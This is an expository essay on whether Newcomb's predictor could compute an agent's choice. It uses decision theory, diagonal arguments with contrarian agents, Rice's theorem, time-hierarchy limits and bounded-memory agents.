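# Can a predictor compute an agent's decision procedure? Computational limits on the predictor in Newcomb's problem

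## What Newcomb's predictor has to know

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of rational choice. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor examined the agent and forecast this choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the forecast.

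| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Discussions of Newcomb's problem usually just assume that the predictor exists. Weber State University's *Newcomb's Paradox*, a teaching page, invites students to imagine it as God, a superior intelligence from another planet, or a supercomputer that can probe the brain. Whether anything could predict the agent's choice, and how much computation that would take, are questions for the theory of computation. The answers depend heavily on who the agent is.

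William Newcomb, a physicist in California, devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party through their mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in the 1969 article that made it famous. Some details have changed since. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's original. Many later writers call the predictor Omega. In the online reference article *Newcomb's Problem*, on Arbital, Omega never plays with the same person twice, so the agent has no reputation to protect and the predictor can't learn from an earlier round with that agent.

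### One box or two

The case for taking only the opaque box is that people who do so tend to end up rich, while people who take both tend to end up with $1,000. The case for taking both is that the opaque box is already full or empty, and either way taking both yields $1,000 more, as each column of the table shows.

Arguing column by column can go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass and wasted effort if he is going to fail, so he decides not to study. He forgets that studying affects whether he passes. Two-boxers reply that Newcomb's problem is different, because a choice made today cannot affect a forecast made yesterday.

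Two general theories support the two answers. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that the agent had performed them, weighting each outcome by its probability given the act. Causal decision theory ranks acts by their expected effects, so an act does not rank higher for indicating a good state of the world that it does not cause. Robert Stalnaker proposed the causal calculation in a 1972 letter, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a developed version in 1978.

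One-boxers and two-boxers still disagree. When one-boxers point to their winnings, causal decision theorists answer that this is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some causal decision theorists grant that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box before meeting the predictor, but they still hold that two-boxing is the rational act once the boxes are set out.

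### How accurate the predictor has to be

Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the probability that its forecast is right, and take R to be the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, gives the evidential calculation. One-boxing is worth R × 1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, since the two-boxer gets the million only when the predictor has blundered. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends one box when

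R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000.

Collecting the terms in R gives 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005.

The causal calculation does not use R. If q is the probability that the million is already in the box, one-boxing is worth q × 1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more for every q, so the theories disagree as soon as R passes 0.5005. The predictor has to be right about slightly more than 5,005 agents in 10,000, when a tossed coin would be right about 5,000 on average. The threshold rises to 0.55 if the opaque box can hold only ten times as much as the transparent one.

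Nozick wanted a far more accurate predictor than this. In a passage that Neal quotes, he wrote, "It is crucial that the predictor is almost certain to be correct", and he presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the accuracy were only 0.6. At 0.6 the evidential values are $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for two, so anyone who accepts the evidential calculation should still one-box. Neal thinks Nozick misjudged what people would do, and lists several philosophers who have since worked with a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time.

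Near-certainty is still useful in one way, because the evidential calculation needs R to be the right number for this particular agent, given everything he knows about himself. An agent with an odd background may suspect that he is among the tenth whom a 90 percent predictor gets wrong, but that suspicion is hard to maintain with a 99.99 percent predictor. Near-certainty is also much harder to achieve. Ordinary statistics might exceed 0.5005 accuracy, whereas Neal argues that near-perfect prediction of a human being would require simulating the person's thoughts.

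The clause about equal accuracy matters because a predictor can be right about most people without being able to tell them apart. Slate reported that readers of *Scientific American* favoured one box by five to two, so a predictor that forecast "one box" for everybody would be right about 71 percent of them. It would be right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer. The opaque box would then contain the million whatever the agent did, and even evidential decision theory would recommend taking both boxes. If R₁ is the accuracy for one-boxers and R₂ the accuracy for two-boxers, the inequality above becomes R₁ + R₂ > 1.001. The sum is exactly 1 for the constant forecast and for a coin flip, so the predictor must be able to tell agents apart at least slightly to create Newcomb's problem.

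### Choice, strategy and decision procedure

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, provides a convenient notation for describing what the predictor has to find out about the agent. It treats the agent as a program with source code S. The program takes in a string X, which encodes all the agent's memories and sensory data, and returns a string Y, which is the decision.

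In these terms, the agent's choice is the output of S on one particular X. Its strategy is the full table of outputs, with one row for every X the agent could meet. Its decision procedure is S itself, the algorithm that fills in the table. Even a simple agent can have a very large strategy. If it makes twenty yes-or-no observations before acting, the table has 1,048,576 rows. Newcomb's problem concerns one of those rows, which contains a single yes or no.

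Suppose a sign on the wall shows the agent the value of R. A program called Calculate reads the sign, works out the evidential value of each option and takes whichever is worth more. A program called Compare only checks whether the number on the sign exceeds 0.5005, and one-boxes if it does. If the sign shows 0.99, Calculate gets $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so it takes one box, and so does Compare. They also make the same choice for every other value of R, so they have the same strategy but different decision procedures. A third program, Always, takes one box without reading the sign. It makes the same choice as the others at 0.99, but at 0.5 it still takes one box while they take both, so its strategy is different.

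A predictor facing any of these programs at 0.99 can forecast "one box" without knowing which one it is. This is possible because, as Dai describes, a program S′ written quite differently from S may return the same output as S on all inputs, or only on some. For Newcomb's problem, the predictor can use any program that agrees with the agent on the one input that matters.

Small changes to the rules can require the predictor to know more. In counterfactual mugging, another case from the same post, the agent can pay $100 if a coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, the agent receives $10,000, provided that the predictor thinks it would have paid on heads. On tails, the predictor therefore needs the row for a situation that did not arise, and watching the agent afterwards will not show whether the predictor had that row right.

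Randomizing agents cause a different complication. Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the agent will decide by something like a coin toss. To apply that rule, the predictor has to know something about the agent's decision procedure. Scott Aaronson's alternative, as Neal reports it, is a predictor that foresees the agent's probability p of one-boxing and puts the million in the box with probability p. This predictor has to know a probability rather than a yes-or-no answer. Neal sees no good reason for the ban on coin tosses, and he observes that some randomness is only apparent. For example, an agent might resolve to take one box if the digits of his phone number add up to an even number. He doesn't know in advance what the result will be, but a predictor that knows the rule and the phone number can calculate it.

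### What the predictor can look at, and what it can do with it

The predictor's evidence about a human agent might be a brain scan or something much cruder. Neal's predictor can measure a person's height, weight and head size, and consult their age, course grades and place of birth. For a program, the obvious evidence is the source code. Past behaviour is available for both, but if Omega never meets anyone twice, the record has to come from other decisions or other agents.

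The predictor has to gather all of this before the agent starts to deliberate. Neal insists that participants get ample time with pencil and paper after the predictor has filled the boxes, because any earlier thinking could causally influence the forecast. Detecting the agent's intention during the examination is therefore not enough, since the agent is free to think again.

The predictor's most direct method is to run a copy of the agent's code on the input the agent will receive and note the output. If the program is deterministic and the input is right, the prediction is certain to be correct, provided the run finishes before the predictor has to fill the boxes.

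A predictor can also reason about code without running it. If a program adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, anyone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can work out that it will return 5,050 without doing the additions. The program Always is even easier to predict, because reading its one instruction is enough to prove what it will do. In the discussion under Dai's post, one participant takes Omega to work this way, reasoning about the agent's program without ever fully simulating it.

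A predictor can use statistics without copying the agent or proving what it will choose. It records what agents with certain features have chosen and predicts the same choice for the next agent with those features. This may be enough for its accuracy to exceed 0.5005.

A predictor that holds the source code has the whole decision procedure but must still work out the choice. If it holds only a record of behaviour, it may find the choice easy to guess, but it cannot recover the procedure, because Calculate and Compare would leave identical records however long they ran.

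### Four classes of machine

Computer scientists compare machines by the questions they can answer about strings of symbols. Predictors can be compared the same way, because a predictor also receives a string (a description of the agent and its situation) and returns one of two answers.

The weakest of the four classes is the finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It reads the string once, from left to right, and each symbol determines its next state. Two states are enough to check whether a string contains an even number of a's. The automaton starts in the state "even", changes state at every a, and answers yes if it ends in "even". A string of a million letters takes no more memory than a string of ten. The phone-number rule can be checked the same way, with an automaton that changes state at every odd digit.

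A finite automaton cannot check whether a string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Suppose it has k states. There are k + 1 counts of a's from 0 to k, so two different counts, i and j, must leave it in the same state. If i b's follow, the automaton gives the same answer in both cases, though the answer should be yes after i a's and no after j a's.

A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with an unlimited stack, of which it can read only the top item. It can do the matching task by putting a token on the stack for each a, removing one for each b, and accepting the string if the tokens run out exactly when the string does. It fails if the string must continue with n c's, because matching the b's has used up the tokens and left no count for the c's.

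A Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer, can move back and forth along an unlimited tape, reading and rewriting as it goes. It can check the string with three letters by crossing off one a, one b and one c on each pass. Turing machines can perform any calculation that an ordinary program can, but this generality means that a Turing machine may run forever without giving an answer.

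Machines with an oracle go beyond it. An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. The usual example is one that tells whether any given program ever stops on a given input. People discussing Newcomb's problem also use the word more loosely. Another commenter on Dai's post models the predictor as an "oracle" that is guaranteed to return the agent's future output, then remarks that an ordinary simulator with access to the agent's source code could fill the role.

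A predictor needs none of this power to be right about one agent in one situation. The right forecast is either "one box" or "two boxes", and a single-state machine that always outputs "one box" is right about Calculate at 0.99. Computing power starts to matter when the same predictor has to be right about a whole class of agents. A finite automaton that reads the phone number is enough if they all follow the phone-number rule, but no Turing machine can be right about all of them if the class contains every possible program.

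## An agent that does the opposite of what was predicted

A contrarian agent shows why no program can predict every program. It finds out what the predictor has forecast about it and does the opposite, taking both boxes if the forecast is "one box" and one box if the forecast is "two boxes". These are the only two possible forecasts, so whichever one the predictor makes is false. Even a predictor that knows exactly how the agent reacts to each forecast has no correct forecast to give it.

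An agent that does the opposite of what was predicted could be built with a little wiring. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. When the box receives a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one.

The contrarian must either learn the forecast from the predictor or compute it by running the predictor's program.

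### Transparent boxes

The easiest way to let the agent know the forecast is to make both boxes transparent. The predictor still uses its forecast to decide whether to put the million in the large box, so the agent can learn the forecast by looking at that box.

The contrarian proves the predictor wrong whether or not the large box contains the million. If the contrarian sees the million, the predictor must have forecast one-boxing, so the contrarian takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. If the large box is empty, the contrarian takes only that box and leaves with nothing.

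A deterministic agent that responds only to what is in the large box must have one of four strategies:

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | Takes one box | "One box" only |
| Takes both | Takes both | "Two boxes" only |
| Takes one box | Takes both | Either |
| Takes both | Takes one box | Neither |

The predictor can be right about three of the agents in the table, but not about the contrarian in the last row, which does the opposite of whatever is predicted. The agent in the third row does whatever is predicted, so the prediction cannot be wrong, and it alone determines whether the agent leaves with $1,000,000 or $1,000.

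When the large box is empty, the contrarian gives up $1,000 to make the forecast false, so proving the predictor wrong has to be worth more than $1,000 to it. The philosopher Michael Scriven makes a similar assumption in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), where he requires that his contrarian value surprising the predictor above anything else at stake in the choice. An agent that takes all the money in front of it is in the second row, and the predictor can foresee that.

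A predictor can also reveal its forecast without announcing it. Scriven's example is an insurance agent who reads a driver's record and refuses him collision cover. The driver can infer that the insurer expects another accident, so he may drive more carefully and prove the insurer wrong. Filling a transparent box reveals the forecast in the same way.

### The diagonal argument

If the boxes are opaque and the predictor doesn't reveal its prediction, the contrarian has to compute the prediction itself. To do this, it needs the predictor's program, the data the predictor used, and enough time to run the program on that data. The contrarian's own program can then be very short. It runs the predictor on a description of the contrarian and returns the opposite of the result.

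The standard proof that no program can solve the halting problem uses the same construction. Suppose that someone has written a program called HALTS. Given the code of any program P and any input x, HALTS always returns an answer in finite time: "yes" if P eventually stops on x, and "no" if P runs forever. With HALTS available, it is easy to write another program, D, which works as follows:

1. Read in the code of a program P.
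2. Run HALTS to find out whether P stops when its input is its own code.
3. If the answer is "yes", go into an endless loop. If the answer is "no", stop.

When D runs on its own code, HALTS has to determine in step 2 whether D stops on that input. If HALTS returns "yes", D loops forever, and if it returns "no", D stops, so HALTS is wrong either way. This is true however HALTS works, so no program can do what HALTS was supposed to do.

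Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because D does the opposite of each entry on the diagonal of a table. The table has a row for each program and a column for each program's code, in the same order, and each cell shows whether the row's program stops on the column's code. D differs from the first program on the first code, from the second program on the second code, and so on, so it cannot be in the list, although the list was meant to contain every program.

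Svozil, in *Undecidability everywhere?*, gives the proof with a subroutine called PREDICT and an "agent" that consults it, which is already close to Newcomb's problem. To get the rest of the way, replace "stops" and "runs forever" with "takes one box" and "takes both". If the predictor always delivers a forecast, the contrarian always makes a choice, and the forecast is wrong. If the predictor gets stuck on the contrarian, it never fills the boxes. The trouble therefore doesn't depend on the agent being a program that might never finish. (Rice's theorem extends the halting result to every property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack.)

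However, the contrarian only defeats the predictor whose program it runs. A different predictor could simulate the contrarian, including its run of the first predictor, and forecast its choice correctly. Someone could then write a new contrarian that runs the second predictor. For every predictor there is a contrarian that defeats it, but it doesn't follow that a single contrarian defeats every predictor.

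### What opaque boxes and a secret algorithm achieve

Opaque boxes prevent the agent from seeing the forecast, and a secret algorithm prevents it from computing the forecast. Keeping the data secret would also work, because an agent that knows the predictor's program but not the results of its own brain scan cannot repeat the calculation.

The standard problem needs some protection of this kind. Neal lets participants know something about the method of prediction, but R still has to be the right number for each participant, given everything that participant knows. R would be wrong for a participant who could run the predictor on himself.

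If the boxes are opaque, an agent that wants to do the opposite of what was predicted has to guess the prediction. Suppose it reasons, "The predictor must have predicted that I'd take one box, so I'll take both." The agent's own program produces that guess, so a predictor that can follow the program can foresee both the guess and the agent's reaction to it. The predictor therefore predicts two-boxing, and the agent, having guessed wrong, does what was predicted.

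The contrarian could instead choose at random, and Scriven calculates how much it loses by doing so. With n options, a randomizing agent surprises the predictor with probability 1 − 1/n, while an agent that knows the forecast can surprise it every time. Knowing the forecast is therefore worth u/n, where u is the value of a surprise. In Newcomb's problem n is 2, so an agent that tosses a coin surprises the predictor half the time.

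### Do both sides have time to finish?

Scriven thought that people could be contrarians who work out what they are predicted to do and then do something else, and that psychology would therefore never be able to predict all human behaviour. He imagines a predictor who infers a person's choice from some body of information. The person wants above all to falsify the forecast, knows what information the predictor has, and can deduce its consequences before choosing. If the information implies that the person will choose option A, the person deduces this and chooses something else, so the information implied something false. Scriven concludes that the predictor's information implies either a wrong forecast or none.

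Scriven suggests an experiment to answer the objection that a predictor who knew everything about a person might name the one act he could not avoid. A predictor guesses aloud whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and Scriven turns the other way. Each guess has one chance in two of differing from what an omniscient predictor would have said. After ten rounds, Scriven has defied every guess, and the chance that none of them matched the omniscient forecast is one in 1,024. He admits that this is "a fairly trivial feat". The experiment also shows only that he can defy a forecast once he has heard it. For unannounced forecasts, he relies on his assumption that the person can always work them out in time.

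Scriven's argument assumes that the predictor and the agent can both have enough time to finish computing. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and attack it in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). Scriven needs the premise because the predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor had enough time, and the agent's success is guaranteed only if the agent did too. But how much each must compute depends on how much the other computes, and Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe that any pair of computing times is enough for both.

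Suppose the agent and the predictor each have to follow everything the other computes and then take one more step. If the agent takes 1,000,000 steps, the predictor needs 1,000,001, and then the agent needs 1,000,002. They can't both finish, because each would have to take more steps than the other. If the predictor finishes and the agent doesn't, the agent never learns the forecast and the predictor succeeds. If the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess.

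For any agent, some predictor can outlast it, and for any predictor, some agent can outlast it. "Both can in principle do enough" sounds like a summary of these two facts, so it is easy to miss that Scriven needs both to do enough against each other. Lewis and Richardson grant him the weaker conclusion that for any predictor there is some agent it cannot predict, but they deny that any single agent is unpredictable for every predictor.

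Scriven could try giving the agent unlimited time, so that it could keep computing until it had either found the forecast or established that the predictor would never finish. But if an agent can have unlimited time, so can a predictor. When both do, neither can finish unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all, so they compute forever. Lewis and Richardson do not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

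They also respond to a common suggestion, that the predictor should work out its forecast and then reverse it. The predictor may do this any number of times, but if it ever reaches a final forecast, the agent will duplicate that forecast and do the opposite, provided the agent has time.

The reply seems right to me for Newcomb's problem with opaque boxes, where the predictor needs more computing power than the agent and the rules allow this. With transparent boxes, the two don't compete on computing power, because the agent doesn't compute anything.

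### Determinism and counterpredictive devices

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, consider an agent who learns the forecast. They require the predictor to write its forecast down at a fixed time, early enough for the agent to see it and react before choosing, so the predictor's speed makes no difference.

The forecast P and the act A are each 0 or 1. A correct forecast requires P = A, but the contrarian's rule is A = not-P, so the predictor would have to solve P = not-P, which has no solution. More generally, if an agent reacts to the forecast by the rule A = f(P), the predictor has to solve P = f(P). The four strategies in the table above are the four possible rules. Rummens and Cuypers expect equations of this kind generally to have no solution. That looks too pessimistic, since with two options only one rule in four gives an equation with no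 solution. With more options, the share without a solution stays below 37 percent if every possible rule counts equally, though real agents may not be spread so evenly.

All of this is consistent with determinism. Suppose the predictor's program prints 0 whenever it finds no solution. The forecast is then 0 and the act is 1, and anyone who knows the set-up, including the predictor, can work this out beforehand. But if the predictor printed 1, the act would be 0. Rummens and Cuypers think Scriven confused whether the information implies the choice, which it does, with whether a predictor inside the world can state the choice without changing it. An observer outside the universe, whose forecast has no effect on anything in it, could predict the choice correctly.

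Ismael asks why no predictor inside a deterministic universe could be the all-knowing intelligence that Laplace imagined in 1814. Part of her answer is that such a predictor could never have the information it needs. However many past events it knows about, the laws allow some other body, which it doesn't know about, to interfere with the next event. In relativity, influences can also arrive from places whose light has not yet reached the predictor. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, prefers Ismael's earlier explanation, from 2016. On that view, the laws of nature are patterns in the whole history of the universe, including the future, and a predictor with a contrarian device in its future cannot already know them.

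The red and green lights don't require such explanations, because one can know how the box responds to each prediction without knowing the state of the universe. Dorst himself remarks, against explanations that rely on measurement error, that one could design a device that responds the same way wherever a lever is within a certain range. Ismael's other explanation fits better. The revealed prediction is one of the causes of the event it is about, and here it helps cause the opposite of what was predicted.

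Victor Gijsbers has claimed that every such case stems from undecidability, the kind of limit that the halting problem illustrates. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, replies that everything remains decidable in some clear examples. The light box supports this reply, because it has only two possible inputs and anyone can try both.

### Two devices that predict each other

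David Wolpert proved a related result about pairs of devices. Each device has a yes-or-no output and a setting that determines which question it answers. To infer the other device, a device must be able to correctly answer both "Is the other's output yes?" and "Is the other's output no?" This means it must have one setting at which its output always matches the other's and another at which its output is always the opposite.

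Wolpert proved that two devices cannot infer each other if every setting of one can occur together with every setting of the other. Suppose they could, and let Y₁ and Y₂ be their outputs. The first device would have a setting that correctly answers "Is Y₂ yes?", so that Y₁ = Y₂. The second would have a setting that correctly answers "Is Y₁ no?", so that Y₂ = not-Y₁. Both settings can occur together, and then Y₁ = not-Y₁, which is impossible.

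The proof does not depend on speed, memory or the laws of physics, so faster machines would not get around it. But it only rules out inference in both directions. Omega can infer the agent's choice as long as the agent cannot also infer Omega's forecast, as in the standard problem. In *Physical Unknowables*, Svozil quotes a broader conclusion that Wolpert drew from his work on prediction, that no computer inside the universe can process information as fast as the universe does.

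### Forecasting the reaction instead of the choice

A predictor might tell the contrarian, "You will do the opposite of whatever I forecast." This is true, but Scriven objects that it doesn't name an option. If there are a hundred options, learning that the agent will avoid number 7 barely narrows down its choice. If there are only two, an onlooker who knows the forecast can deduce the choice, but the predictor still has to decide whether to fill the box.

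A change to the rules makes that possible. The predictor now fills the transparent large box if and only if the agent would take one box on seeing it full, so it needs to predict only the agent's response to a full box. The contrarian would take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the large box empty. The contrarian then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. The forecast is still correct, because it was about what the contrarian would do on seeing a full box. Under this rule, there is exactly one correct way to fill the box for each of the four strategies, including the one for which either forecast used to come true.

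The escape works only if the agent doesn't react to a description of its own strategy. Suppose the predictor announces the whole strategy, "both if full, one if empty", and the agent reads the announcement and does something else. The predictor would then need to describe how the agent responds to such announcements, but if it announced that description, the agent could defy it too.

### Public forecasts that come true

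Election forecasters face a milder version of the problem, because some voters change their minds when they read the forecast. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and also Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, argued that a public forecast can still be exactly right.

Suppose a forecaster announces that a candidate will receive a share x of the vote, and she receives f(x) once the voters have read the forecast. The graph of f cannot be below the line y = x at 0 or above it at 1. If f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never produces a jump in the vote, the graph must therefore meet the line somewhere from 0 to 1. A forecast at that point, which mathematicians call a fixed point, comes true.

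Suppose some voters favour the underdog, and f(x) = 0.6 − 0.2 × (x − 0.5). A forecast of 60 percent would be wrong, because the candidate would then get 58 percent. Solving x = f(x) gives x = 0.7/1.2, or about 58.3 percent, and if the forecaster announces that figure, the candidate gets it.

Scriven objects that f may well jump at 50 percent, because that is where the forecast switches from one winner to the other. Suppose 52 percent of voters support a candidate, but 5 percent of all voters will desert her if the forecast has her winning. Any forecast above 50 percent leaves her with 47 percent, and any forecast of 50 percent or less leaves her with 52, so no public forecast is right. If she had started with 60 percent, a forecast of 55 would have been right despite the jump. A jump can therefore make a correct public forecast impossible, but it doesn't always do so. Scriven adds that Simon's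 forecaster has to know how people would vote without a forecast and how they react to one. A single rich contrarian in the electorate could find out both and make the forecast wrong.

A forecast of whether a single agent will take one box or two can't be an intermediate value like 58.3 percent, and a contrarian makes either forecast wrong by doing the opposite. A forecast of a probability can be an intermediate value, and 50 percent is correct for the contrarian that Scriven thought would defeat such forecasts just as easily. When told that it will do something r percent of the time, this contrarian does it 100 − r percent of the time. That rule is continuous and has a fixed point at r = 50, where the forecast matches the agent's behavior. A predictor that announces 50 percent will still guess the actual choice only half the time, short of the 0.5005 that Newcomb's problem requires.

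To defeat every announced probability, the agent's actual probability of one-boxing must jump at some point as the announced probability changes. For example, the agent can take one box whenever the announced probability of one-boxing is 0.5 or less, and both boxes whenever it is higher. The true probability is then always 1 or 0, and never matches the announced one. This requires the agent to tell exactly which side of 0.5 the number is on. Reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle, avoid the contradiction by answering at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold.

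## Reading the source code of an arbitrary program

Suppose the predictor holds an open contest. Anyone may submit a program, which faces the boxes in its author's place. The program receives a fixed description of Newcomb's problem and is supposed to return "one box" or "both boxes". Before the program runs, the predictor reads its source code and fills the opaque box if it predicts that the program will return "one box". A commenter on Aaronson's blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind* suggested that people are in much the same position, since they can choose which procedure to run but must then hand it to the predictor.

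An author who wants the money should submit a one-boxer such as Always. But the rules let authors submit anything, and the predictor has to decide from the text alone whether each program one-boxes. No predictor can be right about every program, even if its algorithm is secret.

### Rice's theorem

A program may run forever on some inputs, so the table of its outputs can contain blanks. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, is about properties of this table. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. Röger's *Theory of Computer Science C6. Rice's Theorem* (2024), a set of lecture slides, summarizes the theorem as "every non-trivial question about what a given Turing machine computes is undecidable". One-boxing on the contest's input is such a property, because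 Always has it and a program that always takes both boxes lacks it.

The proof is a reduction, which means showing that anyone who could solve this problem could also solve the halting problem. Suppose that some predictor is right about every program. It always answers in finite time, with "yes" if the program one-boxes and "no" if the program takes both boxes or never chooses. To find out whether a program P stops on an input x, write a new program called Detour:

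1. Run P on x and ignore the result.
2. Take one box.

If P stops on x, Detour reaches step 2 and takes one box. If P runs forever, Detour never gets past step 1. Predicting what Detour does therefore also tells us whether P stops on x. We can easily write Detour without running it, so the predictor would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so no program can be this predictor.

Röger proves the general theorem in the same way, with one adjustment. A program that runs forever without answering still has some properties, such as "never takes both boxes". When the property is one of these, step 2 has to violate it, for example by taking both boxes. A "no" from the predictor then means that P stops.

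Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text. A predictor can easily check whether a program is shorter than a thousand characters, or whether it contains the instruction "take both boxes". If the instruction is missing and the programming language offers no other way of taking both boxes, the program will never take both. This check never wrongly rules out two-boxing, but it fails to rule it out for programs that contain the instruction and never reach it. Virus scanners also make mistakes and are still useful, even though Röger lists "Can this code do something harmful?" among the undecidable questions.

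### Programs that never choose

The difficult cases in the proof are programs that never choose, which are odd participants in Newcomb's problem. If the contest admits only programs that eventually choose, the predictor can run each one until it chooses and so always predict correctly.

The contrarian is no exception, because if it runs a predictor that works by running the contrarian, each program waits for the other's output and neither finishes. The contrarian therefore never chooses, so it is ineligible for the contest. However, no program can enforce this entry rule, since checking whether a submission will ever choose is the halting problem again. If an ineligible program is admitted, the predictor may run forever.

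No predictor can both answer for every program and be right about every program that makes a choice. If a predictor always answered, a contrarian program could run the predictor on its own source code and do the opposite of the prediction. The contrarian would then always make a choice, and the predictor would be wrong about it.

### Does the agent have to be less than a general computer?

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Newcomb's Problem* considers an agent that is a general computer, meaning it can run any program given enough time and memory. The commenter argues that Omega must then be a general computer too, because otherwise it couldn't simulate the agent. But then the agent can also simulate Omega and, like the contrarian, do the opposite of what Omega forecasts. The commenter concludes that either the agent is less than a general computer or Omega is more than one, for example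 a machine with an oracle.

This argument confuses what a machine could run with what it does run. A laptop is a general computer, apart from its limited memory, but it is easy to predict when it is adding up invoices. The program Always will take one box even on the most powerful computer in the world. To defeat a predictor, an agent has to run a program that contains the predictor's code and has time to finish. Omega only has to be right about the programs it meets, one at a time, and even a contest with a million entries would include very few of all possible programs.

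The commenter also considers an Omega that sometimes runs forever, and objects that it could never have offered the boxes to an agent it got stuck on. But this seems to count in favour of such an Omega, because it means Omega has already worked out the choice of every agent that does face the boxes.

### Agents with a deadline

Newcomb's problem can be set up so that the agent must choose within T steps of computation, even if it would otherwise think forever. The predictor runs a copy of the agent for T steps and, if the copy has chosen by then, predicts that choice.

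Some programs will miss the deadline, so the rules should give them a default choice. For example, the organisers could treat any program that hasn't answered after T steps as having taken both boxes. Every program then makes a choice, and the predictor can foresee it by running the program for T steps. This holds even for programs written in a fully general programming language and run on a machine with unlimited memory.

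Under this rule, the predictor can predict Detour by running it. Let T be 1,000,000 steps, and count taking one box as one step. Detour takes one box if P stops on x within 999,999 steps, and otherwise gets the default. Running Detour shows the predictor only whether P stops within that limit, which is much easier to determine than whether P ever stops. A contrarian can't defeat the predictor either, because the predictor spends at least T steps running it, and the contrarian doesn't have enough steps left to repeat that work and then reverse the answer.

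A stalling program's payoff depends on the default. If the default is two boxes, the predictor foresees this and the program gets $1,000. If the default is one box, the program gets $1,000,000, the same as Always.

Another version of the rules gives the deadline to the predictor, which fills the opaque box only if it establishes in time that the program one-boxes. A program that performs a billion useless steps and then takes one box may get an empty box. The predictor was wrong about that program, but the author could have written a simpler one. This rule therefore gives authors a reason to make their programs easy to predict.

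### What it costs to run a copy

A predictor that simulates an agent's program takes more steps than the program itself. The standard tool is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program from its text. It can simulate T steps of the agent's program in at most about c × T × log T steps, where c depends on the program but not on T. For a million steps, the logarithm (to base 2) is about 20, so the predictor needs at most about 20 million × c steps.

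The predictor doesn't need the same hardware as the agent. Arora and Barak (2007) observe in *Complexity Theory* that Turing machines seem able to simulate every physically realizable kind of computer with very little loss of efficiency, with quantum computers as a possible exception. The predictor doesn't have to be fast either. If its copy runs 20 times slower than an agent that thinks for an hour, the predictor can start 20 hours earlier, as long as it already has the agent's code and input.

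For some programs, such as one that adds the numbers from 1 to 100, a predictor can avoid all this work by reasoning about the code. But no method can save much time on every program.

The reason is the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. Let t₁(n) and t₂(n) be time limits for inputs of length n. According to the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, if t₁(n) × log t₁(n) becomes negligible compared with t₂(n) as n grows, then some problems can be solved within t₂(n) steps but not within t₁(n) steps. For example, a machine can solve more problems in n³ steps than in n².

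Suppose the contest gives the predictor n² steps to judge a submitted program of length n, and gives the program n³ steps to choose. An author can build the predictor's code into a contrarian. Running that code takes roughly n² steps, times some constant for overhead. If the constant makes the contrarian too slow, the author can add useless comments until n is large enough for n³ steps to suffice. The contrarian then finishes in time, and the predictor is wrong.

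The same argument works for other limits, so no predictor limited to T steps can be right about every agent allowed sufficiently more than T steps. A predictor that must be right about all agents limited to T steps has to run for as long as the agent does, up to a constant factor, on at least some of them. Running a copy of the agent takes only a logarithmic factor longer than this.

### Agents with limited memory

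Real machines have limited memory, and that limit is enough to make a program predictable in principle. Suppose an agent has n bits of memory, including the bits that record its place in the code. It can be in at most 2ⁿ states. If it receives no further input and uses no random bits, each state determines the next, so an agent that returns to an earlier state will repeat the same loop forever. The agent therefore either chooses within 2ⁿ steps or never chooses.

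The predictor can therefore solve the halting problem for such agents by running the agent for 2ⁿ steps. If the agent hasn't chosen by then, it never will. The predictor needs n bits for the copy, about n more for a counter, and a little working space, so about twice the agent's memory is enough.

The predictor may still need an impractical amount of time. An agent with 10 bits of memory has at most 1,024 states, but one with a kilobyte, or 8,192 bits, can have 2 to the power 8,192, a number with 2,467 digits. The predictor can sometimes stop early by running two copies of the agent, one twice as fast as the other. If the two are ever in the same state after the start, the agent has entered a loop. But if an agent uses its kilobyte to count through most of its states before choosing, neither copy will repeat a state within any practical time.

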